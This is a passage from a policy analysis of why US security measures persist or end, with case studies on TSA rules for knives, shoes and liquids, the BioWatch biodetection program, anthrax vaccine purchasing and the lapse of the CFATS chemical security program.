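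| Shoe removal, 2025 | New scanners and several layers of screening | No | Few at first, then Democrats in Congress | The rule ended | The homeland security secretary, without an attack |
| Limit on liquids, 2026 | Scanners that can identify liquids | No | Little organised opposition | The US limit remains; European airports vary | Nobody |

### Scissors and pocketknives

In December 2005 TSA let passengers carry pointed scissors with blades of up to 4 inches and tools of up to 7 inches. According to the Federal Register's *Prohibited Items; Allowing Small Scissors and Small Tools* (2005), cockpit doors, air marshals and armed pilots had made it harder to seize an aircraft, and screeners were spending too much effort on objects that "no longer pose a significant threat." TSA still banned knives, except for plastic cutlery and rounded butter knives.

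The argument that allowing the scissors and tools would save screeners' time was weak. Screeners had found about 1.8 million sharp objects other than knives in six months, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2007) calculated that each screener spent only about a minute a day searching for them. Thirteen of 19 airport security directors said that this change and another made around the same time had freed no staff. TSA's head, Kip Hawley, said he would have allowed the items anyway because they were no longer a significant risk. He stayed in his post until the administration changed in January 2009.

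On the same day, Hawley also announced more random searches, which TSA (2005) called "enhanced" screening. He could therefore present the whole package as an increase in security.

His successor John Pistole made almost the same case for allowing pocketknives. In March 2013 he announced that from 25 April passengers could carry folding knives with blades of up to 2.36 inches, along with golf clubs and hockey sticks. He told Congress that screeners found about 2,000 small knives a day and spent two or three minutes on each, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. That totals 67 to 100 hours a day nationwide, or less than eight seconds a day for each of the roughly 48,000 screeners TSA had in 2007.

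A coalition of flight attendants' unions with 90,000 members campaigned against the plan and began legal action, and Delta and other airlines objected. One union collected the signatures of 140 members of Congress, and families of flight attendants killed on 11 September 2001 sent letters of protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*. Three days before the change was due, TSA postponed it to hear from an advisory committee, as Lowy reported in *Feds delay policy to allow small knives on planes*. Pistole dropped the plan on 5 June.

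The knife ban meets the test for a ratchet, at least for hijacking. TSA judged the threat lower than when the ban began and had the authority to end the ban, but the ban stayed in place.

### Why the knife plan failed

Fear of blame doesn't explain Pistole's behaviour very well. He was the official most exposed to blame, yet he proposed the change and was still defending it in a speech the week before he gave it up. Fear of blame may explain Congress's behaviour better. Members risked almost nothing by objecting, but could have been blamed for the next stabbing if they had publicly supported the plan.

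The flight attendants had a more direct motive, because they work outside the locked cockpit door that protects the pilots and people on the ground. When TSA reviewed its list of prohibited items in 2005, it considered whether someone could use an item to bring down an aircraft, but the attendants were also concerned about being stabbed. A representative of their association told GAO that when pilots open the door in flight, an attendant often stands guard behind a drinks cart, where a terrorist with scissors could attack. TSA accepted that scissors could be used against the crew, but said the same was true of pens and glass bottles.

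The threat to the aircraft had fallen, but the flight attendants' own risk had not clearly changed. Their campaign fits Olson's account of small groups with a lot at stake, except that they were defending their safety rather than their income.

This doesn't explain why the attendants won in 2013 when critics of the scissors change had lost in 2005. Knives were more strongly associated with the 2001 hijackers, and the union leader Sara Nelson said that TSA "was created because of small blades." Opponents also had seven weeks between the announcement and the planned start, compared with less than three in 2005, and Pistole offered no new searches in exchange. Only one attempt failed, so it is impossible to say which of these mattered most. The attendants' own risk probably best explains how the campaign began, and so many members of Congress may have joined it because they feared blame.

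### Shoes

TSA relaxed the shoe rule in stages. It first exempted children under 13 and people over 74, then members of PreCheck. Kristi Noem ended the rule for everyone else on 8 July 2025, after a pilot program showed that TSA's equipment was good enough, according to Santana (2025) in *The airport security revolution gathers pace*.

The equipment was less capable than Noem had suggested. The department's inspector general sent undercover investigators through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives, and wrote to her on 26 August 2025 about an urgent problem. Press reports quoted in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, a release from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, said some body scanners "can't scan shoes." CBS News reported in *A security warning, buried* that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them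 TSA leaders. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for TSA's formal response.

Once the findings leaked, Noem was blamed even though there had been no attack. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, had welcomed the knife reversal in 2013. On 27 February he condemned Noem in a statement from the committee's Democrats (2026), and President Trump announced her dismissal six days later. The statement also condemned her over immigration enforcement, so the shoe rule was only one of several complaints and may have had nothing to do with her removal. In April, Duckworth became the first lawmaker to call directly for the rule's return, according to WTOP (2026). That was nine months after the change, whereas 140 members of Congress had opposed the knife plan within three months.

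When TSA's deputy head announced her departure in August 2026, the American Association of Airport Executives listed the change among her achievements in its *Airport Alert* (2026).

The technology excuse in the earlier model of blame works as long as people believe it. Travellers can't test a scanner, and the department kept the test results secret, so an official could use the excuse to end a useful rule as easily as a useless one. The undercover tests measured what the scanners miss, not how often anyone would try to bring a bomb in a shoe, so they don't establish how useful the shoe rule was. They do show that some of the scanners did not fully replace the rule.

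The assessed threat had risen. Duckworth's letter quotes the department's own warning that war with Iran was causing a "heightened threat environment" at home, but TSA had still not restored the rule.

### Liquids

In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives, TSA banned nearly all liquids from the cabin. About six weeks later, it allowed containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres), based on evidence about the danger and without any new screening machine. The FBI and other laboratories had found that the amounts that fit in a quart-size bag couldn't blow up an airliner, according to Fortune (2025). The full ban had also strained the airlines' baggage systems because more passengers were checking their bags.

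The limit on carry-on liquids has lasted for 20 years. In September 2026, TSA was considering letting PreCheck passengers carry full water bottles at airports where scanners can tell water from other liquids. The agency reportedly lacked the money to install the scanners nationwide, even in PreCheck lanes alone (FOX 29, *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers*, 2026).

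European airports have loosened their liquid limits further, but unevenly. London's Heathrow accepts containers of up to 2 litres, according to Conard's *TSA's Annoying Water Bottle Policy Might Finally Come To An End* (2026). Shannon, in Ireland, adopted the same limit on 7 September 2026, and n-tv's *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg* (2026) reported that a German airport would soon drop the 100-millilitre rule at every checkpoint. Su's *Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor* (2026) reports that many European airports still apply the 100-millilitre rule.

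When officials use new equipment to justify looser rules, the timing depends on budgets and technical approval. Shannon installed its scanners in 2021 but kept the old limit until it upgraded them five years later, as Corry (2026) reported in *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*. The rule can also return if regulators lose confidence in the machines. Schiphol and two other Dutch airports had relaxed the limit but restored it on 1 September 2024 to comply with European Commission guidelines. The threat level had not changed, as Adams (2024) noted in *Schiphol, Rotterdam The Hague, and Eindhoven Airports Reinstate 100ml Liquid Limit*.

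### Whether new equipment makes the difference

One possible explanation is that officials succeed in loosening a rule when they can say that new equipment replaces it, and fail when they can say only that the danger is smaller. The end of the shoe rule, the European changes on liquids and the failure of the knife plan fit this explanation, but the scissors change, the quick retreat from the total ban on liquids and the end of the ban on ordinary cigarette lighters do not. TSA introduced the lighter ban in 2005 and lifted it in 2007 without a machine to replace it.

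The distinction is also hard to draw, because a cockpit door is equipment too, and both Hawley and Pistole relied on it. The door protects the cockpit, as the knife ban did, but it doesn't protect the cabin crew. Perhaps officials can loosen a rule more easily when its replacement protects everyone the rule protected. But that doesn't explain why they were able to allow scissors, which also endanger the crew.

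In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart list eleven relaxations, including the end of routine questions about who had packed a passenger's bags and the end of identity checks at the gate. They write that travellers accepted these changes and that politicians and interest groups raised no focused alarm. As they describe them, none of the changes depended on new checkpoint equipment.

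The list is selective because it was compiled to find changes that people had accepted. It also wrongly includes short knives among the items TSA allowed in 2005. But it contains enough real cases to show that officials don't always need new equipment to loosen a rule. Equipment may matter more for rules that travellers associate with a famous plot, such as those on shoes and liquids.

### Whether officials are too fearful

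Mueller and Stewart conclude that officials are "overly fearful" of the public's reaction to relaxing security measures that aren't worth their cost. As an example of inconsistent standards, they note that Pistole called the cancer risk from X-ray body scanners acceptable. They estimate that risk at about 1 in 60 million per scan, higher than the 1 in 90 million chance they estimate that terrorists will kill a passenger on a given flight.

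Their main calculation covers all the extra money that American governments spent on homeland security after 2001, about $75 billion a year by 2009. They assumed that this spending removed 45 percent of the risk that would exist with no security at all, and asked how many attacks would have to occur without security for the money to be well spent:

attacks per year = extra spending / (0.45 × loss per attack).

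The spending would break even at 1,667 attacks a year like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010, which implies a loss of about $100 million per attack. If each attack cost $200 billion, the spending would break even at one every 14 months, which is still a high rate for attacks on that scale.

Defenders of screening reply that it deters attacks that never appear in the figures. The formula does allow for deterrence, because the 45 percent includes attacks that terrorists decide not to attempt. The reply is more effective against Mueller and Stewart's argument that attacks would be rare. They cite the few deaths since 2001 and the incompetence of most arrested plotters, but both observations come from a country with heavy security, which may have kept more capable attackers away.

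The historical record partly supports the reply. Hijackings of American aircraft fell sharply after January 1973, when the government began requiring airlines to screen all passengers. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that terrorists partly switched to other kinds of attack. This record is good evidence for screening as a whole, but it doesn't show what a ban on very small blades adds.

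Mueller and Stewart accept that particular measures may be worth their cost even if all of them together are not, and the knife ban is cheap. If an hour of a screener's time costs $40 and a confiscated knife is worth $20, then at 2,000 knives a day the ban costs about $16 million a year, or two to three cents per passenger. They cite a figure of $14 million for the value of preventing one death from terrorism, so the ban would have to prevent slightly more than one death a year to justify its cost.

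The ban on small knives probably doesn't prevent many deaths. GAO found no reported attacks with small scissors or tools in the first 14 months after TSA allowed them. This evidence is limited, because a true rate of up to about 2.6 attacks a year could still produce none in that period, though not every attack would be fatal. If keeping the knife ban was a mistake, it was a small one, and Pistole's decision to drop his plan to loosen it is weak evidence of whether officials would give way as easily over a rule that cost billions.

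## BioWatch: a detection program that outlived its evaluations and its parent office

Congress has paid since 2003 for BioWatch, which tests the air in American cities for biological agents, although nobody has reliably established whether it could detect an attack. Like other spending programs, BioWatch needs new money every year, so Congress regularly has a chance to end it if it doesn't work.

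### How it works

BioWatch has more than 600 air samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026), a notice inviting local governments to apply for funds. The areas span 22 states and contain about a third of the US population. Each sampler draws air through a filter. Local staff collect the filters every day of the year and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for genetic material from a handful of biological agents. If the first test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for the same agent and declares an alarm if those are also positive. A local committee of health officials and emergency responders then decides, with federal officials, whether the public is in danger.

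GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) reports that a filter collects air for up to 24 hours, retrieving it and taking it to the laboratory takes up to 4 more, and the tests take up to 8. A result therefore arrives 12 to 36 hours after the sampler captures an agent, depending on how soon someone collects the filter. If an attack is equally likely at any hour, the average wait is about 24 hours.

The delay matters because people exposed to a biological agent feel well at first, and treatment generally works best before they fall ill. A warning that comes a day after the attack may still come before the first patients seek care. But health officials must then confirm it and distribute medicine. GAO considered it uncertain how many lives faster detection would save, because that depends heavily on how quickly officials respond.

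### The launch and the alarms

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003. By adapting equipment already used for other air monitoring, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had samplers in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. It added ten more areas in 2005.

The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, reviewed the program in 2011 and found that its hurried launch had not allowed enough testing of the equipment. They also found considerable uncertainty about how likely a biological attack was, how large it would be, and how the risk compared with that of natural disease or other kinds of terrorism.

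By then BioWatch had a reputation for false alarms. GAO counted 149 alarms from 2003 through 2014 and reported that none was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. When the Los Angeles Times published a critical investigation of the program in 2012, the department's chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, replied that there had never been a false positive. Officials said the tests had correctly detected organisms that occur naturally in the environment, and GAO agreed that such organisms had set off alarms.

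The two sides meant different things by "false." A laboratory result is correct if the genetic material was on the filter, but a mayor deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether there has been an attack. The 149 alarms amount to about 12 a year. If a real attack happened once every 50 years and BioWatch never missed one, only about one alarm in 620 would signal an attack. Officials can't sensibly take drastic action on those odds, so they must seek confirmation first, which uses up some of the time that early detection is supposed to save. The department later adjusted the system to reduce false positives, so the odds may be better now.

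### Three cancelled improvements

DHS has tried three times to improve or replace BioWatch.

| Project | Aim | Ended | Department's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 | Samplers that test the air themselves and report within six hours | April 2014 | The advantages did not justify the cost of a full switch |
| Biodetection Technology Enhancements | Improve the existing system | 2018 | Neither technically feasible nor affordable |
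| Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) | Replace BioWatch | March 2024 | The main technologies were not mature enough |

Work on automatic samplers began in 2003, the year BioWatch launched. Five companies bid for the first round of Generation 3 testing and two won contracts, but one failed to meet the requirements and did not complete the tests. In 2012 GAO recommended that the department reconsider the need for Generation 3 and compare the alternatives before going further. That comparison led the department to cancel Generation 3, and in the same decision it made the existing system its official means of detecting biological agents in the air.

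GAO then examined the existing system and found in 2015 that the department lacked reliable information about the system's ability to detect an attack. Officials said it could detect catastrophic attacks, which they defined as those that would cause 10,000 casualties. But they had never set technical requirements for detecting such attacks, so they could not tell whether the equipment's test results were good enough. The tests had relied on laboratory chambers and substitute organisms because nobody can release live agents in a city. None of the department's computer simulations was designed to use the test results to assess the system against its goal.

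GAO recommended that the department delay upgrades until it had set requirements, measured the system against them and fully described the uncertainties. The department agreed and sponsored workshops and laboratory assessments over the following years. GAO did not think these efforts met the intent of its main recommendation, which it eventually marked "Closed – Not Implemented."

Some critics blame a lack of money. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, quotes a New York Times article from November 2026 saying that attempts to modernise such detectors were "canceled for lack of funding." Mauroni agrees that Congress held the department back, but adds that the department failed to persuade Congress of the need. GAO's record points more to the projects' own weaknesses. More money might have made the second project affordable, but it could not have made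 BD21's technology ready in time for the department's decision.

### The end of the parent office

BioWatch belonged to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which DHS set up during the first Trump administration. The second Trump administration's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed dissolving the office, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. According to fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations*, Congress dissolved it in the department's annual spending act, which the House passed on 30 April 2026, ending a shutdown of the department.

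The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), shows where each part of the office went. Under the act itself, the statement governs how the department allocates the money (U.S. Congress, 2026). Radiation monitors at the border went to Customs and Border Protection, research to the department's science directorate, and training and local grants to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) thought some of these moves made sense but expected the work to lose influence, because a civil service coordinator would replace the assistant secretary who had led the office. He also noted that Congress still had to rewrite the law that describes the office.

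The samplers kept running. The statement gave FEMA $83.7 million for a "Biological Support Program," which, judging by its name and size, is probably mostly BioWatch. BioWatch cost nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015, so its budget would have barely changed in dollars while losing more than a quarter of its value to inflation. At about $85 million a year, 23 years of BioWatch would have cost roughly $2 billion, though the program covered fewer cities in its first two years and the department also spent money on the failed replacements.

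Local funding continued through the reorganisation. The old office had offered $10 million for 20 awards in DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026), which closed to applications on 6 May, six days after the House vote. In July, FEMA published a notice offering $35 million for up to 40 awards of between $100,000 and $6 million, running from 1 August 2026 to 31 July 2031, with a first budget period of one year. Applications were due on 30 July, and FEMA expected to select the recipients the next day. That left almost no time to compare bids, so FEMA presumably expected the existing local partners to continue.

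The notice lists nine performance measures for recipients. They include how much of the time the samplers are working, what share of field staff are trained, what share of filters are collected and delivered on time, and how often the local manager attends committee meetings. None of them measures the chance of detecting an attack. This is reasonable in a contract for collecting filters, because the local crews don't control how sensitive the system is. But every city could score 100 percent on every measure while the question GAO asked in 2015 remained unanswered.

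The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would re-create the office inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, another part of the department, and keep funding BioWatch.

### Poor performance and a lower threat

The criticism of BioWatch is often taken as evidence that the country is still paying for an exaggerated fear. But a detector can be a bad purchase because it doesn't work or because there is little to detect, and only the second reason has anything to do with a ratchet. The yearly benefit of a detector is roughly

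*p* × *d* × *v*,

where *p* is the annual probability of the kind of attack it is meant to detect, *d* is the chance that it detects the attack in time to help, and *v* is the value of the harm that the warning prevents.

Mueller and Stewart cite a value of $14 million for preventing a death from terrorism. If a timely warning would save 1,000 lives, *v* is $14 billion, and a program that costs $84 million a year breaks even when *p* × *d* is 0.6 percent. If the system detects half of all attacks in time, it is worth its cost when such attacks would happen at least once every 83 years. If it detects a tenth, they would have to happen about once every 17 years. An official who doesn't know *d* therefore can't decide whether BioWatch is worth keeping, even with a perfect estimate of the threat.

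GAO and the National Academies mostly raised doubts about *d* and *v*. Neither concluded that *p* had fallen. Officials told GAO they used the department's bioterrorism risk assessment to guide the program, but the National Academies had criticised that assessment in 2008, particularly its method for estimating the probability of an attack. The last full version GAO could cite in 2015 was five years old and did not address all the criticisms. The department had no good way to measure the threat, so a decline could have gone unnoticed.

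The best evidence for a lower threat comes from outside the government. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concludes that despite the Bush administration's fears, terrorists after 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. This suggests that the fear behind BioWatch was exaggerated, at least for those years. But Hummel does not treat the danger as over, and the article's subtitle refers to "the possibility of a dystopian future."

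The department's own statements point to a rising threat. In September 2026, officials in its science directorate said that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). Two months later, the directorate described biological threats as "evolving at an unprecedented pace" when it announced the finalists in a contest for new detection software (Newsroom America, 2026, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*). An agency seeking new detectors has an obvious interest in describing the threat this way, and neither statement includes an estimate of the probability of an attack.

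BioWatch therefore fails the first condition of the test for a ratchet, because no official assessment shows that the threat fell. The directorate also said that traditional detection methods are not sufficient when someone can design a threat by computer instead of taking it from nature. If that is right, the overall threat may be rising while BioWatch detects a smaller share of it, so a higher threat assessment would be a weaker reason to keep the program than it appears.

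### Why the program survived

Even if the threat has not fallen, BioWatch shows how a security program can last more than two decades without proof that it works. The mechanisms proposed for the ratchet can also be tested as explanations for that persistence.

Mauroni attributes the program's survival to fear of blame, writing that nobody wanted to shut down a project that had obvious flaws but "might actually identify a bioterrorist attack in a major city." The department's decisions fit this explanation. It cancelled three improvements, which left the public with the same protection as before, but GAO records no decision to shut down BioWatch itself. An official who cancels an upgrade can say that the old system is still there, but one who closes that system would have no such answer when reporters asked after an attack how many people an earlier warning could have saved.

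However, Mauroni is giving an opinion and cites no official who admitted to such a fear. The way the department judged its options could also explain the decisions. It required evidence that each improvement was better than BioWatch and worth the extra money, but never required evidence that BioWatch was better than having no system. GAO's main recommendation in 2015 had the same limit. GAO advised against upgrades until the department knew what the existing system could do, but did not propose closing the system if the department never found out. GAO had little to fear from voters, so blame can't be the only reason closure stayed off the agenda.

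Local governments have a financial reason to support the program. The grants pay for staff, vehicles, electricity, storage space and, in some places, laboratories, and cities don't have to contribute any money. The 22 states with BioWatch areas elect 44 of the 100 senators. Local officials may also value the program for reasons other than detection. A former official of the parent office, who argued in The Hill that closing it would be "a grave mistake," cited praise from Seattle officials for the committees that oversee BioWatch. A committee that brings health officials and firefighters together could be useful even if the samplers detected nothing, but it would cost much less than the full program.

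If FEMA makes all 40 awards, they will average $875,000, a small amount for a large city. Support from cities may help explain why Congress found BioWatch a new home so easily, but there is little sign that cities had to fight for it. The administration wanted to dissolve the program's parent office but still proposed to fund the program the following year.

Contractors have conflicting interests in BioWatch. Firms that hold its many support contracts benefit if nothing changes, while makers of new detectors would gain more from replacing the system. Mauroni recalls that Northrop Grumman, a large defence company, offered an improved version years ago, but it was more expensive and the department was poorly equipped to test it. The founder of Pilgrim, a start-up working on faster detectors, complained in the New York Times article that promising technology "just languishes." Such companies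 have an interest in high spending on biological detection, but they have mostly failed to secure it. If industry controlled the program, the government would probably have bought a more expensive system by now.

The rational case for BioWatch is that an imperfect detector is better than none while the department looks for a replacement. That argument was reasonable in 2003, when officials had just seen a biological attack and expected a faster system to follow, but it has weakened with each cancellation. From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch could serve as a stopgap until Generation 3, and later until BD21. Since March 2024, no replacement has been close to purchase. The 2026 contest offers nearly $1 million in total prizes, and its finalists had won up to $10,000 each by November, so any system based on their work is probably years away.

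An imperfect detector is also better than none only if its benefits outweigh the harm from false alarms and the good the money could have done elsewhere. The National Academies pointed out in 2011 that planners have to weigh BioWatch against other kinds of disease surveillance. Some alternatives, such as faster reporting by hospitals, would help in natural outbreaks as well as after an attack.

The difficulty of restarting BioWatch is a reason to keep it running, but probably not a strong one. The department put samplers in 20 metropolitan areas in 80 days in 2003, so it could presumably put them back within months. Retraining crews and rebuilding the laboratory arrangements and working relationships in each city would take longer, though a standby arrangement could preserve some of these. BioWatch already provides extra coverage at major public events, and the department could keep that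 part while switching off daily sampling in the cities where the risk is lowest. A careful agency would have compared such options, but it would need the estimate of *d* that GAO asked for in 2015 to do so.

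## Industries that live off security rules, and the chemical program that ended anyway

Companies that hoped to sell BioWatch a better detector mostly failed. Other suppliers have earned far more from the fear of an attack. Contracts show how much they earned, and lobbying records show how many lobbyists they hired. To prove that a company kept a rule or purchase going, an investigator must show that the company gained from the decision, that it lobbied for that decision, and that officials would otherwise have decided differently, but most accounts show only the first two.

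The last part is hard to prove because companies usually lobby for what officials already have some reason to want. Stronger evidence would be a decision that officials reversed after the lobbying, or a similar program that ended because no company supported it.

### Anthrax vaccine

In 2021 Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company, was the only supplier of anthrax vaccine to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines. In a letter to the company, the House Oversight Committee (2021) said Emergent had raised the vaccine's price by 800 percent since acquiring it in 1998. The committee also said the vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's budget through most of the previous decade. A New York Times investigation put the share at more than half, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times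 investigation*.

Two contracts show part of the price increase. Defense Daily reported one worth $400 million for 18.75 million doses through September 2010, or about $21 each. *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract* (Powers, 2011) reported a later one, awarded in 2011, worth up to $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses, or about $28 each, which is 31 percent more.

The vaccine expires, so the government has to keep buying it just to maintain the stockpile at its current size. The earlier contract offered Emergent another $34 million if regulators extended the shelf life from three years to four. A stockpile of 18.75 million doses needs 6.25 million replacements a year if they last three years and about 4.7 million if they last four, so the extension would cost the company about $33 million a year in sales. The offered payment would cover about one year of that loss.

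Emergent lobbied hard against its main rival, VaxGen, which had an $877.5 million federal contract to develop a newer vaccine. More than 50 lobbyists worked on Emergent's side, including former aides to Vice President Dick Cheney, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation quoted in Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine*. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* reports that the lobbyists argued that VaxGen hadn't proved it could deliver, and that Emergent might stop production if the government bought no vaccine for civilians.

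VaxGen discovered in 2005 that an additive meant to strengthen its vaccine weakened it, and then missed a deadline to begin a clinical trial. The government cancelled the company's contract in December 2006, and could have done so without any lobbying. Emergent's campaign may have made officials less willing to give VaxGen more time, but nobody has shown that more time would have produced a working vaccine. Emergent bought VaxGen's candidate in 2008 and never brought it to market, but it already sold an anthrax vaccine and had little reason to hurry.

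The high price is also weak evidence of political influence, because only one company sold a licensed anthrax vaccine. The stockpile isn't a clear example of a security measure that persisted after the threat assessment declined, since the Department of Homeland Security continued to treat anthrax as a serious threat.

Purchases now seem to be smaller. The 2011 contract allowed for $250 million a year, and Fitzhugh (2016) reported in the news service BioWorld on plans to spend up to $1.1 billion more. A company announcement reposted by Quiver Quantitative (2025) described a $30 million order for a newer version, with deliveries to finish by March 2026. These figures aren't fully comparable because the government may have placed other orders.

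### Airport scanners

The evidence about scanner makers is weaker. In December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his underwear. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, then urged the government to buy more body scanners. Rapiscan, which made them, was a client of his consulting firm. TSA soon raised its planned purchase from 878 scanners to 1,800. However, the agency had already planned to buy hundreds, and a bomb that metal detectors could not find gave it an obvious reason to buy more. In 2013 TSA cancelled part of Rapiscan's contract because the company couldn't deliver privacy software that Congress required.

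A scanner manufacturer may earn more by helping to loosen the limit on liquids than by defending it, because airports buy new scanners partly so that they can relax the limit.

### Why chemical companies wanted to be regulated

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) are the clearest test of industry support, because they ended even though the industry backed them. Congress authorised CFATS in 2006 and extended them four times. They applied to about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 sites with hazardous chemicals. These sites had to meet 18 security standards, and federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

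Dow, BASF, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Fertilizer Institute all supported another extension of the chemical program in 2023, although Olson's and Stigler's reasoning could predict organised opposition from the companies that paid for the security measures.

One reason businesses wanted the rule renewed was the money they had already spent complying with it. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (2023), Bill Johnson, an Ohio Republican, said that businesses had invested "billions of dollars in security" and that Congress should not nullify those investments. Ending the rule would not return that money, so the past spending was not in itself a reason to renew. But if the rule continued, new competitors would have to spend the money too, and Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who blocked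 the extension, argued that big businesses often like regulations for this reason.

Chemical distributors disagreed with Paul. The head of their association told 3E, a company that reports on chemical regulation, that 98 percent of the association's members were small businesses. This shows that support extended beyond large companies, but small companies already in the market also benefit if a rule keeps others out. Companies that the rule may have kept out had no association to represent them.

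The program also provided services that companies valued. In a survey of 79 members for the American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024), 96 percent wanted Congress to restore it. Three quarters said it was important to check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot consult, and 56 percent had no adequate alternative. Ninety-two percent said the inspections had helped them design or improve their security plans. One company said private auditors were too expensive, and another said insurers gave their inspections less weight.

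Companies also feared that states would write their own rules if the federal ones ended. In the same survey, 56 percent opposed state programs. A company with plants in ten states can spend less complying with one strict national rule than with ten milder rules that conflict.

The council was campaigning to bring the program back, and the companies surveyed owned only about 11 percent of the regulated sites. The survey is therefore better evidence of why companies supported the rule than of how many did. Most of the reasons they gave would still apply if the threat fell. A company would still want to avoid conflicting state rules and get free advice from inspectors, so industry support for a security rule is weak evidence of the current danger.

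### How one senator ended it

On 26 July 2023, the day before the program's last day, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the House's two-year extension by unanimous consent, a procedure that saves days of debate but that any senator can block. Paul objected. According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), he said he supported terrorism standards, but that companies had fences and insurance long before the program existed. He also complained that the responsible committee had held no hearing on whether the program worked.

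Paul cited a GAO finding that the program duplicated others. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO compared the chemical standards with eight other federal programs and found that six had some overlapping requirements for certain sites. GAO also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some sites altogether.

Paul then offered to let the program continue if the Senate also passed his bill to check every new legislative proposal for overlap with existing programs. Peters refused, saying that several committees had concerns about the bill and that it was unrelated to chemical security. The Senate left for its August recess, and the program lapsed on 28 July.

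Fear of blame did not stop Paul. He told reporters that "nobody will notice" the lapse and that companies weren't going to tear down their fences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. He could risk being unpopular with the chemical industry, and he was known for opposing federal programs.

Paul's objection was effective because the program had an expiry date. If the program had been permanent, he would have needed majorities in both houses to repeal a rule that 409 representatives had just voted to keep, and the industry could easily have stopped him. The same coalition had already defeated the Trump administration, which proposed in February 2020 to end the program's funding. The National Association of Chemical Distributors' *NACD Comments on Proposed 2021 White House Budget* (2020) reported objections to the proposal, and Congress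 extended the program that July.

One senator's objection explains why the program lapsed in July 2023, but not why it was still lapsed in September 2026, since the Senate could have passed an extension by the slower route. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, tried to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, as 3E reported. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would have set aside $70 million to run the program again. In May 2025 more than 100 members and staff of the distributors' association went to Washington to lobby for the program and other causes, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Advocates Converge on Capitol Hill for Security, Tax Reform*. Nearly everyone supported the program, but apparently few of those who controlled the Senate's schedule thought it was worth several days of the Senate's time or a concession to Paul, who became chairman of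 the homeland security committee in 2025.

A cybersecurity law with similar backing has survived so far. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and banks and utilities want Congress to extend it through 2035. A stopgap measure keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. An expiring law's chances of renewal may depend more on being included in a bill that Congress has to pass than on the size of the industry behind it.

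### What happened to the inspectors

The program's roughly 100 inspectors had a direct stake in keeping it, and their union spoke up for them. They had to cancel their visits as soon as the law lapsed, and they moved to ChemLock, a voluntary program that offered free advice to chemical sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran both programs and kept most of its chemical security staff for more than a year after the rule ended.

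Between September 2024 and September 2025, that staff shrank from 214 people to 52, according to GAO, after the second Trump administration encouraged federal employees to resign. The number of authorised posts fell only from 224 to 207, so counting posts would miss most of the decline. The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting 178 posts and $40 million and ending ChemLock, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026). In August 2026 the department still listed ChemLock among its services, though CISA had greatly reduced it.

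The watchlist checks were a small and seemingly cheap part of the program. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on them, roughly a dollar for each of the 500,000 people it was checking when the law lapsed. The checks identified 13 people on the list. Being on the list does not show that someone planned an attack, and the department did not say what happened to the 13. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department refused, citing privacy, legal and resource problems.

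Nobody knows whether the lapse has made the country less safe. A month afterwards, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, warned that the risk was growing every day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023). Three years later, the agency had not assessed the effects. It no longer kept its old inspection data in a form that GAO could use, and it had put a new assessment of risks to the industry on hold. Its last complete assessment dated from 2015. Researchers could have used the lapse to test whether companies keep up their security without a rule, but the government stopped collecting most of the data they would need.

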